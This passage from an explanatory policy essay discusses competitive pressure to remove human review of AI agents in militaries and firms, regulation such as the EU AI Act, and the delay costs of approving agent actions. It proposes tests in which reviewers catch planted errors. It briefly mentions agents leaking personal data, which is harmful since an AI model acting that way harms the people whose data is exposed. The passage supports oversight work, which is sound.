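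Checking that the other side keeps its promise would also be hard. Inspectors can count missiles, but software that requires human approval today may not require it after they leave. A reply too fast for any person to have approved would reveal the change, but too late. If the first strike were decisive, there would be no later chance to punish the cheating. Agreements about where forces are stationed are easier to check and can give both sides more time to decide.

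### Firms that use AI agents

Firms can face the same pressure when a rival stops reviewing its agents' work. Anthropic says that users on its business plans who turn on its automated check submit about 25% more code changes, though they may have been more productive anyway.

But firms aren't always in the delegation game, because faster work can make all of them and their customers better off. It can also benefit the firms while harming other people, for example if the firms' agents leak personal data. The firms would then have no reason to agree to slow down, so a government would have to protect the people harmed.

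Firms have an advantage over countries here, because a government can write rules for all the firms in its market. The EU's AI Act, for example, applies to companies that supply AI systems in the EU wherever they are based. But *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) finds the Act's oversight rules ill-suited to agents designed to work largely without people. Many agents also fall outside the "high-risk" category, which carries most of the Act's duties, and the EU has delayed those duties until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system.

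Regulators could require firms to show that their reviewers catch planted errors, or that the limits on their agents work in tests, rather than only requiring human approval. This evidence would be easier to verify than whether a reviewer was paying attention during routine work.

Firms would still worry about losing to rivals outside the regulator's reach. How far they would fall behind depends on how many actions they review. An agent that takes an action every 30 seconds and waits for a careful answer every time needs about 111% longer to finish its work. If it waits for answers only on the 22% of actions that Waghmare and Sufi's system would have flagged, it needs about 24% longer. A firm could reduce the delay further by giving the agent other work while it waits, or by making more of the agent's actions reversible.
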